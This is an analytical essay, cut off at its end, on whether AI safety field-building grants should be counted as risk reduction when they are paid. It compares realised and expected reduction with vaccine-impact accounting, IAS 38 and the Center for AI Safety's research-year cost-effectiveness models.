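# Whether Funding for AI Safety Field-Building Should Count as Risk Reduction Today

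## Field-building and two ways to state its effect on risk

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Some of its funding buys a safety result directly, such as a test that reveals whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Field-building is instead spending on training people, founding institutions or establishing norms. *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site that many people in the field use, defines it more loosely as efforts at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community.

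Field-building takes years to reduce risk, if it does so at all. A course taken in 2026 may lead to a useful experiment in 2029, which may change how a company trains its models in 2030. To add up how much risk AI safety spending has removed so far, we therefore need a recording rule, a convention for when to count a benefit. The rule can count a benefit when the donor pays or only when the benefit arrives.

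### What the money pays for

One example of training is BlueDot Impact, which started in 2022 as an organisation that teaches AI safety. Its chief executive says it has raised $71 million in total, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's donors. This year it also began making grants at scale, including some of up to $200,000 to people who want to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

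One example of an institution is Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research, which is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it granted Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever. Because Resolution will do its own research, the grant is close to paying for results. But on the day of the grant, the money had paid for an organisation that had not yet produced any findings.

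The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, is trying to make inspections between the leading AI companies a norm. Manifund describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million for whoever initiates these inspections, under independent supervision and with help from the companies' peers. The inspections would cover security risks that arise before a model's release, such as a leak from a lab or a model's escape from the isolated environment where developers test it. They will have become a norm only if companies continue them after the prize money is gone.

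### The size of the field

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. These totals include direct research, so they give only an upper limit on the donor's commitments to field-building.

Other donors are smaller but growing. Manifund expects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Both figures are uncertain because the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its grants in this area by 1 November 2026, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its target. Manifund's table also counts some money twice, because donors give to one another. Its 2025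 figure for Coefficient is $409 million, because it adds up all the grants in the public lists of two Coefficient funds, while Coefficient's own count is $351 million.

The number of people working on AI safety is harder to measure than the funding. Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from some 400 in 2022, but that excludes many academics who do safety work under another label. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate for the companies that build the most capable models. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one.

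Published output has grown fastest. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of which topics get into AI conferences, counts 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers at the conferences it covers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

Dollars, staff and papers measure effort. Judging whether that effort has reduced risk requires a definition of risk reduction, and two are in use.

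### Realised and expected reduction

The critical period is the time when AI systems become able to cause a catastrophe and safety measures succeed or fail. Nobody knows when it will come.

*Realised reduction* is how much lower the risk would be if the critical period began now, given only the work already done and the decisions already made. *Expected reduction* is how much an action lowers today's estimate of the total risk, averaged over when the critical period might come and what people might decide before it.

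Both are counterfactual effects, or differences between what happened and what would have happened without the action. A course whose students would all have become safety researchers anyway has zero effect in both senses. Both effects are measured in percentage points. A fall in risk from 10% to 9% is one percentage point, and a basis point is a hundredth of that.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) comes closest to estimating the realised figure. McAleese put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 50% if someone created a superintelligent AI that same day, meaning one far better than the best human minds in practically every field. He thought the risk might be 90% or higher if nobody had done any alignment work. His low-end figure was the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which assumed that humanity would put serious effort into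 the problem before such an AI arrived. McAleese also guessed that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point.

On these guesses, work done by 2022 would have reduced the risk from 90% to 50%. The further drop from 50% to 10% would be, very roughly, what people still expected from future work (Ord's figure also allows for the chance that no such system appears this century). The numbers are unreliable. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and a reduction of forty points from the small field before 2022 fits badly with one point a year from the larger field after it. But he separated the risk today from the risk after further work, and a claim about risk already removed has to do the same.

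Few people would object to calculating the expected risk reduction from a training course. The dispute is over whether to count that figure as "risk removed so far", alongside the effects of safety measures already in use.

The calculation itself is ordinary expected-value arithmetic. For each date at which the critical period might come, take the risk without the programme, subtract the risk with it, and weight the difference by the probability of that date:

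> expected reduction = Σₜ P(t) × [R₀(t) − R₁(t)]

P(t) is the probability that the critical period comes at date t. R₀(t) is the risk of catastrophe at that date without the programme, and R₁(t) is the risk with it.

### An invented programme

Suppose a training programme costs $1 million and brings in 10 researchers, who start work after two years. Each researcher-year before the critical period lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. The critical period comes at year 1 with 20% probability, at year 5 with 40% and at year 10 with 40%. These figures are invented and simplified. For example, a researcher-year has the same value whenever it occurs, whereas some models discount later research.

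If the critical period comes at year 1, the researchers have not started and the programme has achieved nothing. At year 5 they have worked for three years, which makes 30 researcher-years and 0.03 points. At year 10 they have worked for eight, which makes 80 researcher-years and 0.08 points. So the expected reduction on the day of payment is

> 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.044 percentage points,

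or 4.4 basis points. The realised reduction on the same day is zero. It is still zero after two years, and after three years, when the researchers have one year of work behind them, it is 0.01.

The expected reduction also changes as time rules out possible dates for the critical period. Once year 1 passes without a critical period, years 5 and 10 each have a 50% probability, and the expected reduction rises to 0.055.

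| Moment | Realised reduction (points) | Expected reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Day of payment | 0 | 0.044 |
| Critical period comes at year 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 1 has passed without it | 0 | 0.055 |
| Year 3 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| Critical period comes at year 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Year 5 has passed without it | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Critical period comes at year 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The two columns match once the critical period comes, whenever that is. They differ only before then, which is when donors and researchers write their reports.

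Both columns need the figure of 0.001 points per researcher-year, which nobody has measured in real life, but only the expected reduction also needs a forecast of when the critical period will come. Someone who thinks the critical period has a 60% chance of coming in year 1, and a 20% chance each of coming in years 5 and 10, gets an expected reduction of 0.022 points at payment, half of the original figure for the same programme. That person still agrees that the realised reduction is zero at payment and 0.01 points after three years.

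The formula multiplies the risk with the programme and the risk without it by the same P(t), so it fits only a programme that doesn't change the timing. This limit matters particularly for field-building, because recruits may take jobs that speed up AI development. If some of the 10 recruits did so and brought the critical period forward by a month, the lost month would add about 0.08 percentage points of risk, using McAleese's guess that each year of alignment research reduces risk by one percentage point. That is nearly twice the reduction expected from the programme. Estimating the effect of such a programme requires calculating the total risk with and without it, using separate dates for each case, and taking the difference.

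### Which safety work would help if the danger came today

A questioner once asked Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for the best examples of safety research that had reduced existential risk, to learn whether technical research helps directly or mostly through second-order effects. Christiano replied that the two are hard to separate, because developers will not deploy today's algorithms as they stand, and if an algorithm works, somebody would probably have found it later anyway. Much of its value comes from helping researchers develop later algorithms sooner and giving them practice at the relevant kind of progress.

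He then suggested a more definite version of the question. If machine learning suddenly and unexpectedly reached a dangerous level, which safety techniques would the companies that already train the largest models use? His example was a scenario in which those companies suddenly gained a vast amount of computing power.

Christiano's first candidate was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, together with the best available ways of evaluating those answers. He thought companies' in-house experience with the method would help. He expected a moderate benefit from the discussion of debate and iterated amplification, two proposals for using AI systems to help people judge the work of AI systems. He thought experience with adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs that make it fail, would affect how carefully companies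 did it at scale, and that the general arguments about AI risk would make people more likely to notice warning signs and pause. He saw a modest chance that interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, would detect a serious problem in time for people to change course.

Christiano added that the composition of the teams working on alignment and the governance of the companies deploying AI would probably be quite important, but harder to trace back to safety work. Field-building pays for people and institutions, so it can have effects of this kind. If a course five years ago trained someone who now works on one of those teams, that person would be at work when the sudden progress came, and the course has a realised reduction. Christiano's test excludes only field-building that has yet to produce anyone or anything. He was unsure how useful the test is for setting priorities,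 because he thought most work has mostly indirect effects.

The test is also broader than the definition of realised reduction. Christiano let the companies react to the emergency and adopt any techniques they knew of. Realised reduction includes only decisions people have already made, so a published technique that no company uses adds nothing to it. Adopting a technique may mean paying for extra computation or delaying a product.

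Field-building therefore depends on more later decisions than research does. A finished technique may need only one. A student on a training course has to choose a career in safety, an employer has to hire them, they have to pick a topic that turns out to matter, the research has to succeed, and then a company has to adopt the result. If each of these steps goes well 80% of the time (another invented figure), the finished technique has an 80% chance of reaching use and the student's eventual work has about a 33% chance. A properly calculated expected reduction already includes those failures. In the invented programme, the figure of 0.001 points per researcher-year includes them because it averages over researchers who achieve something and researchers who achieve nothing.

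### The case on each side

People who want to count field-building when the money goes out can argue that a donor has to choose today, and that the choice depends on expected reduction. Coefficient Giving argues that resources that arrive today are worth more than resources that arrive in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. A total that stays at zero in the meantime gives no credit for early money. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of Coefficient's capacity-building team, suggests that people in technical or policy roles might have more impact in capacity building. If so, a total without it leaves out some of the most productive work. The effect on careers is already visible. An essay also called *Building the field of AI safety* cites a Coefficient survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific field-building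 project among the most important factors in their choice of path. They can add that published research also depends on later decisions to reduce risk, so a rule that counts papers but not courses needs further justification.

People who would wait to count this funding as risk reduction have several arguments. A claim that risk has already been removed should still be true if the critical period began tomorrow, and for a course that has just enrolled its first students, it would not be. The reduction also depends on later decisions by people who have made no commitments, and any of those decisions could go the other way. Because expected reduction depends on a forecast of dates, two careful people can estimate very different amounts for the same programme. Some of the recruits would have entered the field without the programme, and nobody can tell how many when the money is paid. Finally,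 a course, a fellowship and an employer may each claim credit for the same researcher, so that the total counts one person's work three times.

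## How vaccination programmes and company accounts record benefits that come later

Vaccine funders and companies also pay now for benefits that come later, and both have settled rules for recording them. Vaccine funders credit the deaths they expect to prevent to the year of the vaccination, even if those deaths would have happened decades later. Companies that train their staff record a cost but no asset.

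### Three ways to count the deaths a vaccine prevents

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) protects against the main causes of cervical cancer. Girls get it at nine or older, and most of the deaths it prevents would have occurred decades later. Anyone estimating how many lives HPV vaccination saved in 2025 has to decide whether to count the deaths that earlier vaccinations prevented that year or the future deaths that vaccinations given that year are expected to prevent.

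The Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, a network of research groups led from Imperial College London, makes these estimates for low- and middle-income countries. Nobody can observe prevented deaths, so each group models deaths from a disease with and without vaccination and takes the difference for each age group and year up to 2100. The Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium (2019) describes three ways of adding up these differences.

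The *calendar-year* method takes a single year and includes people of all ages:

> deaths prevented in 2025 = deaths in 2025 without vaccination − deaths in 2025 with vaccination

The *birth-cohort* method follows everyone born in one year for the rest of their lives, or until the models stop in 2100:

> deaths prevented for people born in 2015 = their deaths in all years without vaccination − their deaths in all years with vaccination

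The *year-of-vaccination* method has two steps. For routine vaccination, the consortium first works out an average effect per person:

> deaths prevented per person = deaths prevented over the lifetimes of everyone due for vaccination in 2000–2030 ÷ number of people fully vaccinated in 2000–2030

It then multiplies that average by the number of people who completed their vaccination in the year in question:

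> deaths prevented by vaccination in 2025 = deaths prevented per person × number of people fully vaccinated in 2025

Suppose clinics vaccinate 1,000 ten-year-old girls in 2025. By the consortium's average for HPV, this will prevent about 15 deaths. The year-of-vaccination method records all 15 in 2025. The birth-cohort method records them under 2015, when the girls were born. The calendar-year method records none in 2025 and spreads the 15 over later decades, when the deaths would have occurred.

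The consortium's 2019 projections for 73 countries show how much this matters. They cover all vaccination in those countries over 2021–25. The figures are in thousands of deaths prevented, averaged across models.

| Vaccine | Calendar year | Birth cohort | Year of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV | 0 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| Hepatitis B | 390 | 5,200 | 5,300 |
| Measles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

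Measles mainly kills children under five, so the three methods nearly agree. Hepatitis B mainly kills people over 40, and the year-of-vaccination figure is almost 14 times the calendar-year figure. For HPV, the same five years of vaccination prevent no deaths when counted by calendar year and 1.3 million when counted by year of vaccination. Model uncertainty can't explain that gap, because the ranges are 0 to 3,400 deaths and 1.0 to 1.6 million, respectively.

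The birth-cohort figure for HPV is higher still, at 1.9 million, but it covers different girls. Those born in 2021–25 were all too young for the vaccine when the period ended, so the figure depends on doses that clinics had yet to give. The 1.3 million figure counts only doses planned for those five years.

*How can the public health impact of vaccination be estimated?* (Echeverria-Londono, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares the methods and finds the calendar-year count the most intuitive. But that count cannot link a benefit to a particular round of vaccination. In the 2060s it could show many deaths prevented by the HPV vaccine even if every clinic had stopped giving it decades earlier. The year-of-vaccination count makes that link, which helps with planning and budgets. However, its simplest form applies the same average to every dose, so it counts a dose given in 2029 as preventing as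 many deaths as one given in 2001, although better treatment may have left fewer deaths to prevent. The paper also describes a version that calculates a separate average for each birth cohort.

### How Gavi reports future deaths

Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines in lower-income countries, counts a vaccine's benefits in the year it is given. Gavi's *Investment Opportunity 2026–2030 Technical Appendix* (2024) explains that this method links money and doses to their effects, whenever those occur, and lets Gavi compare vaccines that prevent disease at different ages. A funder that counted benefits in the year they occurred would see no benefit from HPV vaccine for decades and might spend everything on measles vaccine. Supporters of counting field-building early make the same argument when they point out that a donor has to choose today.

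Gavi calls its measure "future deaths averted", but often drops the word "future". Gavi's *2025 Annual Progress Report* gives 2.2 million future deaths averted in 2025 and calls this "the most lives saved in a single year". A press release from Gavi (2025) announced that its vaccines had saved at least 1.7 million lives in 2024, but another Gavi page describes the same 1.7 million as future deaths that vaccines given in 2024 will prevent.

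HPV vaccine probably accounts for a large part of the 2025 record. Gavi has helped to protect 95 million girls so far and estimates that this will prevent 1.9 million deaths, or about 20 per 1,000 girls. More than 35 million of these girls completed their vaccination in 2025. At the same rate, they account for roughly 700,000 of the 2.2 million prevented deaths recorded for that year, and nearly all of those deaths would have occurred decades from now.

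The Gavi measurement framework for 2021–2025 acknowledges that the organisation sometimes uses "lives saved" for communication purposes, and that deaths decades away can be hard to explain. It also says the figure may be too high because the models compare vaccination with no vaccination at all, although some countries would have bought the vaccines without Gavi. A training programme likewise overstates its effect if it counts recruits who would have entered the field anyway.

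Gavi also reports a measured result separately, which lets readers see how much of its claim is about the present. Gavi (2026) told its board that deaths of children under five in the countries it supports fell from 59 per 1,000 births in 2019 to 52.6 in 2024. In the same document, it reported that vaccinations in 2021–24 averted more than 5.5 million future deaths. The death rate comes from surveys and death records, but poverty, war and nutrition also affect it. The estimate of deaths averted isolates the effect of vaccines, but it comes from a model and includes deaths that would not have happened yet.

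### What Gavi does with its own capacity building

Some of Gavi's spending resembles field-building more closely than vaccination does. For example, Gavi has helped to strengthen the management of national immunisation teams in Ethiopia, Pakistan, Nigeria and other countries. Gavi calculates future deaths averted from the number of people immunised, so better management adds to the figure only when more people are immunised.

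Gavi tested a framework for measuring management capacity directly, but found it difficult to track progress without burdening countries with more monitoring, and decided not to go ahead. Its projections for 2026–2030 also leave out the emergency stockpiles that countries use against outbreaks of cholera, Ebola and other diseases, according to Gavi's *Frequently Asked Questions Investment Opportunity 2026–2030 impact estimates*. The stockpiles surely have some value, but the amount depends on whether outbreaks occur.

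Gavi takes some credit for programmes that outlast its funding. When a country starts paying for a vaccine that Gavi helped to introduce, Gavi keeps counting the vaccinations for five years. It expects this and similar indirect support to account for about a tenth of the future deaths it averts in 2026–2030. Gavi still counts the benefit only when someone gets the vaccine.

This weakens vaccination as a precedent for counting field-building as risk reduction when the grant is paid. Gavi counts an averted death decades before the death would have happened, but only after the vaccine has been given. A grant to train vaccination managers adds nothing to Gavi's count of future deaths averted on the day Gavi pays it.

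### Why companies treat training as an expense

When a company buys a machine, it records an asset and spreads the cost over the years of use, but it normally records the whole cost of training staff as an expense straight away. This follows from the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets*, the international accounting standard for assets without physical form, such as patents.

IAS Plus' *IAS 38 — Intangible Assets* summarises three tests for an intangible asset. The company must be able to identify it as a distinct item, expect future economic benefits from it, and control it, which means having the power to obtain those benefits.

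Training usually fails the control requirement. Under paragraph 15 of the Australian version of the standard, published by the AASB, a company may be able to identify the skills its staff have gained and may expect them to keep using those skills for the company, but it "usually has insufficient control over the expected future economic benefits" of skilled staff and training. For example, an engineer can finish an expensive course, resign the next month and take the skills to a competitor.

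Under paragraph 14, a company can have control over technical knowledge if that knowledge is legally protected, for example by copyright or by employees' duty of confidentiality. The standard therefore treats training differently from protected knowledge, even when a company expects to gain equally from both.

### A vaccinated girl and a trained researcher

A girl who has had her last dose of HPV vaccine doesn't have to do anything more to be protected. If her doctors later find a cancer early and cure it, the vaccine was less necessary than estimated in the model, but she was still protected without any further decisions. A trained researcher's contribution depends on later decisions, such as whether the researcher chooses a career in AI safety and whether anyone uses the work.

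The consortium counts only people who are fully vaccinated, so recipients have no decisions left to make when the benefit is counted. To apply the same rule to field-building, we would have to decide what corresponds to the last dose. A donor might choose the payment, while a stricter reader might choose each finished year of research or the point when a company uses the research.

The size of the effect is also much better known for vaccines. Gavi's estimates use at least two models per disease, and the consortium's highest figure for HPV deaths prevented by year of vaccination is 1.6 times its lowest. No such models support the invented training programme's figure of 0.001 percentage points per researcher-year.

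The table applies these rules to that programme and shows the total risk reduction recorded so far, in percentage points, if the critical period comes at year 5.

| Rule | Day of payment | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of vaccination, with payment as the last dose | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Year of vaccination, with each researcher-year as a dose | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Calendar year | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
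| IAS 38 | $1 million expense, no asset | No new entry | No new entry |

The first row shows what happens if nobody revises the entry. Vaccine modellers revise theirs with full new model runs every two to three years, and a donor who did the same would also end at 0.03. The second row matches the realised reduction throughout. The calendar-year row is stricter because it includes a benefit only when the danger itself arrives, just as the HPV count includes an averted death only when the woman would have died.

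The IAS 38 row has no percentage points because accounts don't measure a change in risk. Recording training as an expense with no matching asset doesn't mean the training was worthless. The board that revised IAS 38 described intangible assets as resources that a company controls and expects to benefit from itself, according to the IFRS Foundation's published reasons for the standard. If a trained engineer leaves for a competitor, the first company loses the benefit, but society still has a trained engineer. Similarly, a donor to AI safety loses nothing when a researcher moves from one safety organisation to another that can make equally good use of them.

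Applied literally, the control test would also exclude far more than training. Gavi doesn't legally control the immunity of the girls it helps to vaccinate. A donor who funds a safety technique and publishes it deliberately gives up control so that every AI company can use it. The test therefore can't justify counting published research but not courses, since the donor controls neither.

The reason for the test still applies to part of the problem. A donor can't make recruits stay in safety work, and some may take jobs that speed up AI development, which would be a loss to society as well as to the donor. A company that has promised to take a safety measure may also withdraw the promise. In these cases the benefit can disappear after the money is spent, whereas the engineer who changes employer takes the benefit to the new one.

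## The Center for AI Safety's model of research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and runs field-building programmes, published models that count future research much as Gavi counts future deaths averted. The models credit a programme, before it starts, with the research its participants will probably do over the rest of their careers. They are the most explicit attempt so far to count the benefits of AI safety field-building when the money is spent, and they express those benefits in years of research instead of percentage points of risk.

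The Center commissioned the models to help it choose between programmes, including some of its own, and warned that it did not necessarily endorse every number. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four student programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers three programmes for people who already work in machine learning.

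### How to build a research year

The model measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time research (50 weeks of 40 hours) done today by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to make them fail. A year of research that differs from this standard counts for more or less than one QARY.

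The Center for AI Safety first weights each year of research by the type of researcher. It counts a professor's year as ten scientist-years, and an engineer's or PhD student's year as a tenth of a scientist-year. For students, it also estimates the chance of each career, since a student has to pursue safety seriously, usually get into a good PhD programme, and then find a research job. Someone who finishes a PhD counts as about 0.67 scientists on average, which accounts for the chance that they don't find a research job and the small chance that they become a professor.

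Ability and relevance are also exchange rates. If an hour of one scientist's work is worth two hours of an average scientist's, the first scientist has an ability of 2. Relevance compares topics in the same way. The Center considers research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, 10 times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. It gives some other topics a relevance of zero.

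Time enters in three ways. People are less productive early in their careers, some leave AI altogether, and the modellers value later research less than research today. The full calculation is

> QARYs per participant = researcher type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral sums over the 60 years after the programme starts. The programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

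The modellers begin with a simple case that leaves out discounting. A programme spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working from year 2 to year 60. The programme leads those who become researchers to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. It therefore produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 per $1 million.

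### The Atlas Fellowship and a conference social

The Atlas Fellowship scored lowest, and a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, scored highest. Atlas gave selected high-school students a scholarship and a 10-day residential programme, mainly about rationality but with some AI safety. The modellers replaced the simple assumptions with their own estimates one group at a time, and the totals changed as follows.

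| Assumptions included so far | Atlas Fellowship (QARYs) | NeurIPS social (QARYs) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 130 | 180 |
| Likely careers and researcher type | 350 | 400 |
| Ability and relevance | 3,100 | 2,100 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and discounting | 43 | 150 |

The first figure for Atlas implies roughly 110 students at 1.16 QARYs each. Their estimated career prospects are better than the 2% chance in the simple case, which raises the total to 350 QARYs. The modellers gave the students an average ability of only about 1.1, so nearly all of the ninefold rise in the next row comes from the topics they would work on. In the last row, the total falls by a factor of about 70, mainly because high-school students will not do much research for many years.

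The social had about 300 attendees. The simple case for professionals gives each of them a 1% chance of switching to adversarial robustness for 60 years, or 0.6 QARYs, which makes 180. Many attendees were professors, so the average attendee counts as about 2.2 scientists. The modellers then assumed that the event raised the average relevance of attendees' research by about 0.05, five times the rise in the simple case. Finally, the time adjustments shrink 60 years of research to the equivalent of 4.3 years today. The published result can be reproduced, approximately, from these figures:

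> 312 attendees × 2.2 × 0.051 × 4.3 years ≈ 150 QARYs

The social produces about 3.5 times as many QARYs as Atlas, and Atlas cost about 1,700 times as much ($9 million compared with $5,200). Most of the gap in their final scores therefore comes from the difference in cost.

### The results

The two comparison rows in this table give the model's estimates for paying a researcher directly. In both, the funding moves someone with 10 times average ability from an irrelevant topic to research on trojans, and the benefit ends when the funding does.

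| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Comparison: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Comparison: one scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
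| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Hypothetical: workshop with smaller prizes | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Hypothetical: prize on a more relevant topic | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The figure of 29,000 doesn't mean that a donor could get that many research years by spending $1 million on socials. The modellers expected socials to scale much less well than workshops and prizes, and a conference has a limited number of people to invite. The cost column also covers only the organiser's budget. Universities and companies pay the attendees' salaries for the decades of research that the model credits to the event, whereas the $500,000 for a scientist pays for that scientist's own year of work.

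The Atlas figure has other problems. The organisers were too busy to discuss the assumptions, so the modellers chose optimistic values where they were very unsure. They also used the cost of recent programmes even though Atlas was about to reduce its stipends, and they left out any benefit outside technical safety research.

The size of the benefit depends most on the assumption about relevance. The hypothetical prize has a smaller budget than the Trojan Detection Challenge, but the Center considers its topic 10 times as relevant as trojans, and it scores 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the challenge. The modellers found that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's result by a factor of 1,000. Changes to less disputed assumptions, such as costs and job prospects, mostly changed the student results by less than a factor of about three.

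The modellers estimated how a programme changes the relevance of participants' research by asking practitioners what participants would work on with and without it, then adjusting the answers for consistency. A footnote to *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* says this is "not a robust method" for such an important number. It recommends comparing participants' research before and after the programme with that of a control group.

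### Why a later research year counts for less

The Center for AI Safety's model reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay. A research year starting in eight years is therefore worth 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 of one today, and about six of them equal one current research year. Eight years is roughly how long a student entering the third year of university would take to finish a PhD.

Their reason is that research subfields often grow exponentially at first. One more researcher makes a much larger difference in a field of three people than in a field of 300, and people who arrive early can also influence the field's direction. The modellers suggest that mechanistic interpretability might have had 20% more researchers by 2023 if it had begun a year earlier. They also found a rate of 30% plausible, and thought that if advanced AI arrived earlier, that would be a further reason for a high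 rate.

The field's growth since then gives some support to these numbers. The number of full-time staff at AI safety organisations grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. If the value of one more researcher were inversely proportional to the number already in the field (a simple assumption that the modellers do not make), that growth would imply a discount of about 29% a year. But fields do not grow this fast for long. If growth stopped after five years, crowding would not justify any further discount, and later research would be worth about a fifth as much as research done at the start.

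Some people would set the rate below zero because they think the most useful safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts, which researchers will have only later. The modellers replied that researchers can already study forms of deception and power-seeking in current language models, and that work on benchmarks and evaluations should remain useful even if the design of AI systems changes. They accepted that some topics would become more relevant as models advanced, but still thought a rate of 20% or even 30% was justified.

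If each year of delay makes research 20% more valuable (a discount rate of −20%), 0.23 of a research year eight years from now is worth as much as one research year today. At a discount rate of 20%, it takes six future research years to match one today. So two people who agree about everything else can differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of a student who will start research in eight years.

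This disagreement can change which programmes look best. At the 20% rate, the Trojan Detection Challenge is slightly ahead of undergraduate stipends, by 390 QARYs per $1 million to 340. Without any time adjustments, stipends lead by 18,000 to 5,500. The discount is the largest of these adjustments, but those for changes in productivity and for people who quit AI also contribute to the reversal.

As the rate falls, student programmes improve relative to professional ones, and at very low rates undergraduate stipends become the best programme overall. Those rates are presumably negative, because with no time adjustments the NeurIPS social still leads stipends by 394,000 to 18,000. The student group is the best student programme at very high rates and ties for last at very low ones, because some of its members are PhD students who will do research soon. The order of the professional programmes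 never changes, since all of them are meant to influence research that starts immediately.

### What readers questioned

One reader of the professional analysis examined the code for the NeurIPS social and found that attendees' average relevance rose by about a quarter, from 0.206 to 0.257. The rise seemed to come from crediting 103 people with a 0.2 increase each and dividing the total by 400 attendees, although the model averages only about 312. Correcting that mismatch would change the result by less than 30%. The reader's larger concerns were whether a social could really produce about half a QARY per attendee and where the figure of 103 came from, and the thread answers neither.

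Another reader asked how the modellers had estimated the number of people whose research these events changed. The modellers said they had relied on practitioners' beliefs and would accept better data that contradicted them. They argued that the ranking of the professional programmes didn't depend heavily on these beliefs, because the estimated effects on relevance differed by a factor of only about two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. The reader was not convinced, because a workshop that redirected 100 times as many researchers as a social would change the ranking, and the factor of two was one of the beliefs in question.

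The comparison with directly funded researchers also confused readers of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, who wondered how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years of research. The explanation was that the scientist has 10 times the average ability and works on a topic with 10 times the standard relevance, which multiply to 100. Adjusting for discounting and productivity reduces this to 84.

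A reader then looked for the tenfold ability in the code and could not find it. Every ability setting in the parameter files was one, as was the average ability the code printed for each model. The reader asked where the 10 came from, and nobody replied in the thread. The published figure of 84 fits the explanation, so the factor may enter elsewhere in the code. Without the factor, the comparison would fall from 170 to about 17 QARYs per $1 million, and the student group, at 140, would look about eight times as good as funding a scientist instead of slightly worse.

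Readers also asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the Center's own views, and whether the results had changed the Center's spending. The modellers had already described most of their assumptions as second-hand estimates made after "a short moment of thought", and said the models had helped with the Center's evaluations. They didn't report any decision that the results had changed.

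The Center does not appear to have published revised results since 2023. Others have borrowed parts of its method. One person used the 20% rate to estimate roughly that AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, produces 75 QARYs per $1 million, and noted that the real figure would be lower because newcomers take time to enter the field. A later calculator for individual careers also weights research years by quality, but it uses different weights and does not re-estimate the programmes in the 2023 table.

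### Why the modellers stopped at research years

The modellers considered measuring programmes in basis points of existential risk. They agreed this would make different kinds of work easier to compare, but it would need strong assumptions about how much research reduces risk. An organiser can find out how many people attended a course, what they work on afterwards and whether they stay in AI, and use the answers to improve the next course, but nobody can observe a fall in the probability of catastrophe in the same way.

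Research years are worth recording as an intermediate benefit because two donors who disagree completely about the value of safety research could still agree that a course produced five more of them than it would have with a different syllabus. They could later check that claim against the students' careers.

However, the QARY only partly avoids the difficulty. It leaves out the absolute size of the effect but still depends on relative sizes, which are among the least certain inputs in the model. To call trojans research 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, the Center must judge how much each helps to prevent a catastrophe. A donor who wants numbers that others can check would do better to publish the unweighted research years next to the QARYs.

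QARYs also leave out people who do no research, including, as the modellers acknowledge, politicians, lobbyists and military leaders. A course that trained a successful regulator would therefore score zero for that graduate. The models omit interactions between programmes, and thresholds such as the number of researchers a new topic needs before it can sustain itself. The modellers suggest setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other benefits, but do not say what it should be.

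The invented programme from the first section shows how a QARY count differs from a claim about risk. Suppose its 10 recruits are average scientists who work on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, stay at peak productivity until year 60, and would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. At the 20% discount rate, the programme produces

> 10 × ∫₂⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt ≈ 29 QARYs.

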